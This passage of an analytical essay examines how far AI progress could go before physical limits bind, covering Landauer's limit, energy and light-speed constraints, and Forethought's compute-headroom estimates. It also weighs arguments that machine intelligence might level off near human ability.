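Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to calculate a limit for AI chips. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit answer erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for the steps in between. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per joule. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³, so their efficiency could double between 21 and 22 times before reaching the limit.

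Both inputs are debatable. Nvidia's B200 chip performs around 4.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second on about 1,000 watts, or 4.5 × 10¹² per joule, and gets close to 10¹³ only with less precise 4-bit numbers. Using the 8-bit figure adds about one doubling. But an ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains several hundred logic gates. If each gate loses about one bit, the ceiling is about thirty times lower, which removes about five doublings. For chips built from ordinary gates, 18 doublings is probably a better estimate.

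Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate loses none, because you can work out its input from its output. AND can also be made reversible, using a gate with three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that computers could do any calculation using only reversible steps. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards, which returns its memory to its original state without erasing anything.

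A reversible computer has no minimum energy use per operation. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) describes reversible circuits that engineers have built, which give off considerably less heat than conventional ones. However, real computers make errors, and correcting an error means erasing a bit, which takes energy. Reversible circuits also have to run slowly to save much energy, so they need more chips to do the same work in the same time.

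### One kilogram of matter

Lloyd mainly asked how fast matter could compute, whatever the technology. In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann had argued from quantum mechanics that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, Bremermann's limit is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Critics objected that he had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

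Lloyd used a theorem that Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in the 1990s. A system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a clearly different state. Flipping a bit is such a change, so the system can perform at most 4E/h operations a second. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

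Nobody should expect to build this computer, because it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for a limit that is a thousand times lower for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation.

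Lloyd's calculation for ordinary solid matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If most of them stored one bit each, and each bit could flip 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

A modern AI chip with its mounting weighs very roughly a kilogram. It performs about 10¹⁸ elementary logic operations a second, counting each arithmetic operation as a few hundred logic operations. Its speed would have to double about 73 times to reach the limit for ordinary matter and 109 times to reach Lloyd's ultimate limit. Lloyd made a similar comparison with the computers of 2000 and found that Moore's law would need 250 years to close the gap, though he thought the law was highly unlikely to last that long.

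Energy would usually run out first. If the ordinary-matter computer erased one bit per operation at room temperature, one kilogram of it would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, about 170 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### From the power grid to the Sun

The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.5 × 10¹² watts. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre facing the Sun, and the Earth's cross-section is 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the planet receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Roughly half of that reaches the ground. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in total, about two billion times as much as the Earth receives.

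The table shows how far today's electricity supply is from each of these limits, with two illustrative growth rates. One is 3% a year, about how fast electricity use has grown recently. The other is one doubling a year, which is close to Binder's estimate for an economy run by robots.

| Energy source | Watts | Doublings | Years at 3% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight at the ground | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 15 | 340 | 15 |
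| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 16 | 370 | 16 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 47 | 1,090 | 47 |

Solar panels convert about a fifth of the light that hits them, which takes away two more doublings. Nobody will cover the oceans and forests with them either. Capturing the Sun's whole output would require a vast swarm of collectors in space.

If the energy supply doubled every year, it would use all the sunlight on Earth within a generation, but by then it would be tens of thousands of times larger than it is now.

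### The speed of light

To go beyond the Sun, a civilisation has to travel, and Sandberg's light-speed limit then applies. The region within reach gains at most one light year of radius a year, and its volume is proportional to the cube of the radius R, so the volume grows by at most a fraction

3/R

a year, with R in light years. At 100 light years this is 3% a year, and at 1,000 light years it is 0.3%, which means one doubling every 230 years. A civilisation could grow faster for a while by making better use of the space it already occupied, but once it had done so, it could grow only as fast as it spread.

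An economy that doubles every year would reach this limit when R is about 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star. Fast exponential growth would therefore have to become cubic almost as soon as it left the solar system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the galaxy contains about 200 billion stars. Going from one star to all of them takes between 37 and 38 doublings. The far side of the galaxy is about 75,000 light years away, so at light speed these doublings would take an average of 2,000 years each.

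Spreading to other galaxies might take surprisingly little effort. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described how a civilisation could dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch self-copying probes towards every galaxy they could reach, which is around four billion galaxies if the probes travelled at 99% of the speed of light. An intelligence explosion might make the launch possible, but the probes would take billions of years to reach most of their destinations.

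### The reachable universe

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, which also limits how far anything can ever travel. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that a light signal sent today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Telescopes can in principle observe regions up to 46.4 billion light years away, so we could affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can see.

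That still leaves about 20 billion galaxies with at least 10²¹ stars. Going from one star to 10²¹ takes 70 doublings. If every star were as bright as the Sun, which is a generous assumption, their combined output would be about 117 doublings above today's electricity supply. An economy that doubled its power use every year would reach that total in about 117 years. The speed of light makes this impossible, because it would slow growth long before then.

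The radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light year each year, and about three galaxies a year become unreachable. By the 3/R rule, the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion, which Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives as a reason not to rush. In about 150 billion years, nothing will be able to leave our small group of galaxies.

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much computing a civilisation could ever do in such a universe. They imagined a shell of self-replicating machines moving outwards at nearly the speed of light, turning matter into radiation and beaming it home. A beam sent from more than halfway to the horizon would never get back. The expansion of space also stretches and weakens the radiation on its way. The most energy the civilisation could collect is about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

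Accelerating expansion also sets a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because the horizon emits faint radiation. Dividing the total energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives a maximum of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law could not last more than 600 years.

Those 600 years correspond to 400 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit. If today's computers together process about 10³⁰ bits a year, only about 300 doublings remain, and a thousandfold error in that guess would change the number by only ten. An explosion couldn't use many of those 300, because they depend on the universe cooling to its minimum temperature, which will take more than a trillion years. At room temperature, the same energy would erase only about 10⁸⁸ bits, which leaves about 190 doublings.

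All of this depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. The unknown cause of the acceleration is called dark energy. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) notes that if dark energy varied over time, the amount of the future within reach would change. Since 2024, the DESI galaxy survey has reported hints that dark energy does vary. If the acceleration stopped for good, the total within reach might have no limit, but growth still could not be faster than cubic.

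The universe may well be infinite. Nautilus' *Could the universe be finite* calls this "a reasonable default view", and *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites a study that found, with 99% confidence, that the universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the part we can observe. An infinite universe would not help, because nothing beyond the reachable region could ever supply energy to anyone here. An earlier paper by Krauss and Starkman, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, mentions that extreme gravity might allow information to cross the boundary of this region. Unless something like that is possible, the strong argument against a FOOM is right in its first step, that the matter and energy within reach are finite.

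### Limits that come sooner

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a sceptical forum essay, concedes that a limit which appears only after AI has consumed the universe would be "a bit too late for us", but argues that closer limits will stop AI much earlier, beginning with the slowdown of Moore's law. It quotes Intel's chief executive saying in 2015 that a new generation of chips was taking nearly two and a half years instead of two. On its own, that slowdown delays growth more than it limits it, since ten doublings would take 25 years instead of 20. To show that a limit is close, the essay would need evidence that few doublings are left.

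Chips still have some room to improve. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the energy efficiency of today's kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold, or between seven and eight doublings. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach that limit in about 15 years. Going further would require a different technology.

Electricity is another nearby limit. Forethought's figures imply that AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. That share could grow perhaps a hundredfold, to between 10% and 30%, which is fewer than seven doublings. AI's electricity use has been growing far faster than the total supply, but once its share stopped rising, its use could grow only as fast as the supply, which would take 23 years to double at 3% a year.

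Construction also takes time. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the delays in different parts of AI development. Training a leading AI system takes about three months. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but doubling the number of chips takes about a year, judging by the growth of Nvidia's sales. Building new factories takes years. All of these delays might shrink as AI improves.

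The limit on training data is harder to count in doublings because it depends on what the text contains as well as how much of it there is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that existing data contain little about skills that people can't easily put into words, or about the circumstances in which people use them. More computing power alone would not supply this information.

### How much room is left?

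Forethought has made the most detailed attempt to estimate how much room for improvement remains. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently software uses it. If new software needs half as much computing to produce an equally capable AI, effective compute has doubled. Forethought estimated how far software, chip technology and chip production could each go before reaching physical limits, setting aside regulation and other human obstacles.

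| Source of improvement | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | 40 |
| Chip technology | 10⁶ | 20 |
| Chip production, using energy on Earth | 10⁵ | 17 |
| Chip production, further gain from energy in space | 10⁹ | 30 |

The software estimate starts from human learning. Forethought estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood. If the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, it will learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. Software could also become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not search for the best possible design. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that these further gains could be a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. The total possible gain is therefore a factor of 10⁹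 to 10¹⁵, or 30 to 50 doublings, and Forethought used the midpoint.

This row is the least certain in the table, and an explosion in software alone would depend entirely on it. Researchers' estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by several powers of ten, and an error in that speed or in the training figure changes the result by the same factor. If AI matched human experts after 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁹, the remaining headroom would be a hundred times smaller. The gains beyond the brain are a matter of judgement, because nobody has built a learning system more efficient than the brain.

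The chip technology row is the Landauer calculation, rounded down. Reversible computing could raise it, and conventional logic gates could lower it.

For chip production on Earth, Forethought multiplied a hundredfold increase in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold increase in energy from solar power. The second factor looks optimistic. It would raise today's electricity supply to about 10¹⁶ watts. To produce that much, panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight would have to cover more than half of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Covering only 5% of the surface would lower the estimate by between three and four doublings. The estimate for space is too low, because a billion times 10¹⁶ watts is less than 3% of the Sun's output.

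If all the rows for Earth are right, effective compute could grow by a factor of 10²³, or about 76 doublings. Forethought calls this a rough research note, and Davidson and colleagues call their own estimates "very rough". Adding the rows also assumes that progress on one doesn't depend on the others. Still, if software had only 30 doublings left, chips 12 and production 12, the total would be 54.

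Davidson and colleagues report that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that constant pace, AI would use up the whole 10²³ of headroom in 23 years. They suggest one doubling a day as a theoretical limit, since some improvements to a trained AI take only a day to make and test, and a population of fruit flies can double its number of brains in about a day. Chip factories are much harder to copy than flies, however. At one doubling a day, the same headroom would last 11 weeks, though Davidson and colleagues do not forecast this speed.

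One scenario they find fairly plausible has a much nearer limit. Software improves a thousandfold (ten doublings) in a burst and then slows down, after which progress has to wait for better chips and new factories.

Roughly a thousandfold increase also separated GPT-2 from GPT-3, and GPT-3 from GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software has room for about four more jumps of that size, chip technology for two, and chip production for between two and five. Seventy-six doublings of effective compute would therefore produce about eight such jumps in ability, if the past relationship between compute and ability held.

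## Could the ceiling lie close to human ability?

Intelligence might not rise far, even with enough energy for 76 doublings of effective compute. If machine ability levelled off slightly above the best human experts, an intelligence explosion would end almost as soon as it began, far short of the physical limits. This is probably the strongest remaining form of the S-curve objection.

Intelligence itself might have a low ceiling, or great intelligence might achieve little that human intelligence can't. Noughts and crosses illustrates the second possibility. The game is simple enough for a careful child to play perfectly, so even a far more intelligent opponent can do no better than draw.

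### Knowledge needs experiments

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* puts the ceiling near the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows. It argues that a brilliant person who grew up in a rainforest would become very good at identifying plants but would not suddenly discover quantum physics. AI likewise learns from what people have written. Once it has absorbed that, it has to find out new things through experiments, which take time. Simulations can't replace experiments, because they contain only what their programmers already know or assume. Games are an exception, since a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess.

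This argument gives a reason for the ceiling to be near human level. But a mind that knew everything in the world's libraries would be far beyond any person, and it could make discoveries by combining what it knew. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described related blood problems in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers go numb in the cold. Hardly anyone had connected the two, and he suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small trial published in 1989 supported the idea.

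Intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose one of a million possible explanations is correct, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes-or-no answer. Testing the explanations one at a time could take a million experiments. If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining explanations, 20 are enough. A clever enough experimenter could design all 20 in advance and run them together, finishing in a month. More intelligence would not help beyond that point, because 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about half a million possibilities. The need for experiments therefore limits how much intelligence can help, but human scientists may be far from that limit.

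### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a "complexity brake" in 2011. By their definition, scientists who study a natural system more deeply need increasingly specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so their understanding grows more slowly (quoted in Walsh, 2016, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*). They expected this to happen with research on the mind.

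According to AI Impacts' summary, *The Singularity Isn't Near* concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, partly because a detailed scientific understanding of the brain was unlikely by then. Slow progress in understanding the brain could delay an intelligence explosion without putting a ceiling on intelligence.

It also matters less if engineers can build minds without understanding the brain. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentaries on his earlier paper, the philosopher David Chalmers answered a similar objection, that designing superhuman AI would require complete self-knowledge. He pointed out that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a quite different route from ours. Companies have since built language models without a detailed theory of the brain, which supports his point.

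Progress may still slow in the sciences in which people hope to use AI. Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Stricter safety rules explain some of that fall, and more intelligent researchers would not shorten a clinical trial that has to run for five years.

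### Chaotic systems

Some things are hard to predict because small uncertainties grow exponentially. Scientists call such systems chaotic, and the weather is the usual example. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 1%, the error doubles every day and a half, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 100%. A starting error of e then allows a useful forecast for

1.5 × log₂(1/e) days,

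which is ten days for e = 0.01. Each extra day requires measurements about 1.6 times as precise. Five extra days require ten times the precision, and an extra month requires a million times. If an AI somehow reduced the starting error a thousandfold, it could forecast 25 days ahead instead of ten.

The real limit may be tighter. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow fastest. Each improvement in measurement would then add less time than the one before, and no forecast could be useful much beyond about two weeks. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* puts the present limit at three days, but useful forecasts now reach nine or ten. If Lorenz was right, people are already more than halfway to the ceiling.

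The essay's author thinks politics and war are similarly unpredictable, so that even an AI a thousand times smarter than us would have to rely on guesses that soon lost their value. That seems right for long-range forecasts. But a competitor only needs better guesses than its rivals, and people can often control what they can't predict. Some fighter jets are so unstable that no pilot could fly them unaided. A computer keeps them steady by measuring each small deviation and correcting it many times a second, without forecasting the jet's exact motion a minute ahead.

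### Problems that grow exponentially

Other problems are hard even when nothing is uncertain. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would take about two years for 20 cities and ten million years for 25. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 22 cities in the same two years.

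Some methods do far better than checking every route, but most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case quickly. Ramez Naam suggested that designing minds might be a problem of this general kind. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence required, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team. The successor would be 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so progress would stall.

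*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against this family of arguments, points out that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent. Naam also assumed a fixed amount of computing power, but an AI could use more.

The essay's main reply is that theorems about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Real problems are often easier, and an approximate answer is usually good enough. Mathematicians have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 locations. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

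That last figure shows that people found an excellent route despite the problem's exponential difficulty. But it also means that no intelligence, however great, could shorten the route by more than about 0.05%. For problems that people already solve this well, the ceiling on achievement is close to human ability. Even then, a small improvement can matter in a competition. If a shipping company's profit is only a few percent of its revenue, cutting its costs by 1% could give it a large advantage.

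Naam also used chemistry and protein folding as examples of how quickly difficulty grows. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It did not need to simulate every atom, but it did need experiments, because it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over half a century.

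Some problems are impossible for any computer to solve. For example, no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop, and Walsh notes that no amount of growth in computing power would change this. But this limit doesn't put the ceiling near human ability. Chalmers observes that if human minds are themselves a kind of computer, the same theorem applies to both mice and Einstein, even though their abilities differ greatly.

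### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written extensively about the brain, offers a more physical argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy, and he expected its software to be less than 1% efficient as well. Cannell thinks the comparison with the thermodynamic minimum is misleading, because a design can be good and still be far from a physical limit, just as a car can be well designed though it is far slower than light.

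Cannell prefers to ask whether the brain is on the Pareto frontier, where no design can improve in one respect without getting worse in another. He estimates that the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second on 10 watts, which is 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would reduce that to 10⁻¹⁹ joules, still about thirty times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, but a synapse does more than erase a bit and has to do it reliably. He argues that only a reversible computer could use so little energy per operation, and that such a machine would have to be much larger or slower, or worse in some other way.

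If Cannell is right about energy, intelligence per joule may have a ceiling not far above the brain, but the ceiling on total intelligence could still be much higher, because an AI can use more energy. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as ten million brains. The brain also has to fit inside a skull that can pass through the birth canal. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and its signals travel at up to about 100 metres a second, roughly two million times slower than light in an optical fibre. Cannell writes that brains sacrifice speed for energy efficiency. With plenty of electricity, a machine could be built to sacrifice energy efficiency for speed.

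Yudkowsky considered speed very important. He argued that a fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but many slow processors can't always imitate a fast one, because some steps have to wait for others. Cannell replied that doing one thing at a time wastes most of a modern chip, and that the most successful AI systems are highly parallel, like the brain. Both claims can be true, since today's chips are parallel and still take only about a billionth of a second per step.

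The dispute over software is harder to settle. Cannell notes that evolution found similar solutions in many separate lineages and that AI researchers later arrived at similar ones, so he doubts that a vastly better design remains to be found. But evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and it could only modify brains that already worked. Cannell also says that the human brain need not be perfectly optimised for intelligence. His argument supports his main claim, that an AI could not become vastly superhuman within days, better than it supports a low ceiling.

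### The space of possible minds

The general argument for a high ceiling is that there is no special reason for humans to be at the top. Chalmers (2010) thought it unlikely that human processing is anywhere near the physical limits. He later added that it would be surprising if the intelligence needed to build a civilisation were also close to the highest possible. The first species able to build cities is probably not much more intelligent than it needs to be, because it would start building before evolution had time to make it much more intelligent.

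He also considered whether human intelligence might be a local maximum, where every small change makes it worse even though better designs exist. He thought this unlikely because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a designer, unlike evolution, can jump to a very different design without passing through worse ones.

Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* estimates that about a hundred billion human minds have existed and calls them "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. The size of that space is weaker evidence than it sounds for a ceiling far above human ability. The space of possible bridges is also vast, but the strength of steel limits how far any of them can span. Walsh seems about right that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to a limit, and little reason to think the limit must be far away. As an example of a limit that nobody designed,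 he cites human social groups, which seem to be limited to between 100 and 250 stable relationships.

Even if far more intelligent minds are possible, self-improvement might never reach them. Chalmers considered a sequence in which one AI designs another that is 10% more intelligent, the next gain is 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never exceeds 21.4%. He regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, but expected the gains to grow instead. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many people as intelligent as Turing could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem fair, so the example is weak evidence about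 the hundredth round of improvement.

### Speed, copies and coordination

A ceiling on intelligence would not stop AI from surpassing people in other ways, such as speed. Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It might think no better than they did, but it would work about 160 million times faster.

Walsh answers arguments from speed by saying that a dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess. This is a good objection if the AI being sped up is weak. It has less force if the AI is already as able as a good scientist, because scientists make more progress when they have more time.

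Chalmers' example has a different weakness. Much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building and running factories, which employed more than 100,000 people. A team that finished its calculations in a second would still have had to wait years for the uranium and plutonium. Speed therefore helps most in subjects such as mathematics and software, where most of the work is thinking.

Copying may matter even more. Training a top human Go player takes more than 15 years and produces one player, who will eventually retire, whereas a company can copy a trained AI in minutes. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI could run about 20 million expert-level AI researchers, roughly twice the number of full-time human researchers in the world. Copies could also share what any one of them learned, while a human expert must spend years teaching each student. But doubling the number of researchers would not always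 double the number of discoveries.

### Where AI has passed human experts

AI already outperforms the best people in some areas, which rules out a ceiling at human level there. Chess is the clearest case. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016, with the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Komodo's rating was 476 points higher, which gives it an expected score of

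1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. The ratings come from separate pools of players, so the comparison is rough. If Komodo won 94% of games and Carlsen the rest, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. A moderate advantage in each game can become a nearly certain win overall.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The best human players had been far from perfect, even after thousands of years of Go. But Cannell warns against generalising from this, because the rules of Go describe everything that can happen in the game and a small, fast network can learn them. AlphaZero, a successor, also practised on far more games than any person could play in a lifetime. Skill at a game also has a ceiling. From the usual starting position,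 the strongest chess programs now draw most of their games against each other, which may mean they are close to perfect play.

Mathematics is much larger than any game, but a computer can still check a proof written in a language such as Lean, which spells out each logical step. If an AI produced hundreds of new theorems with correct Lean proofs, those proofs wouldn't show that the theorems were important or that their formal statements matched what mathematicians meant.

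If most of the theorems passed both tests, they would be evidence against a ceiling at existing human knowledge, at least in a subject where AI can check its own work without a laboratory. They would not show how much higher the ceiling is. Human mathematicians might have proved many of the same theorems if enough of them had spent the time, so a large collection could be better evidence of speed than of deeper insight.

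AI has also done well at persuasion, a social skill whose results a computer can't check by logic, as Lean checks proofs. In experiments, language models have often changed people's minds about as well as human persuaders, and sometimes better. They might do so through wide knowledge and quick replies, without understanding people any better. The room for improvement depends on the audience. If a charity's canvassers persuaded one person in ten to donate, no persuader could get more than ten times as many donors from the same crowd.

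AI still does worse on work that depends on judgement, as METR found with its longer tasks. A low ceiling could explain this, but so could a lack of training on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. To tell which, researchers would need to see whether AI stalls at about the level of the best experts despite much better training, and in most such work it has not yet reached that level.

Superhuman judgement might also be hard to recognise. Suppose an AI investor beats the market by an average of 1% a year, while luck typically moves its annual return by 10 percentage points either way. It would take about 400 years of results to be reasonably sure the advantage was real. Business strategy and politics offer even fewer clear results, so the lack of proven superhuman performance in these fields is only weak evidence of a ceiling.
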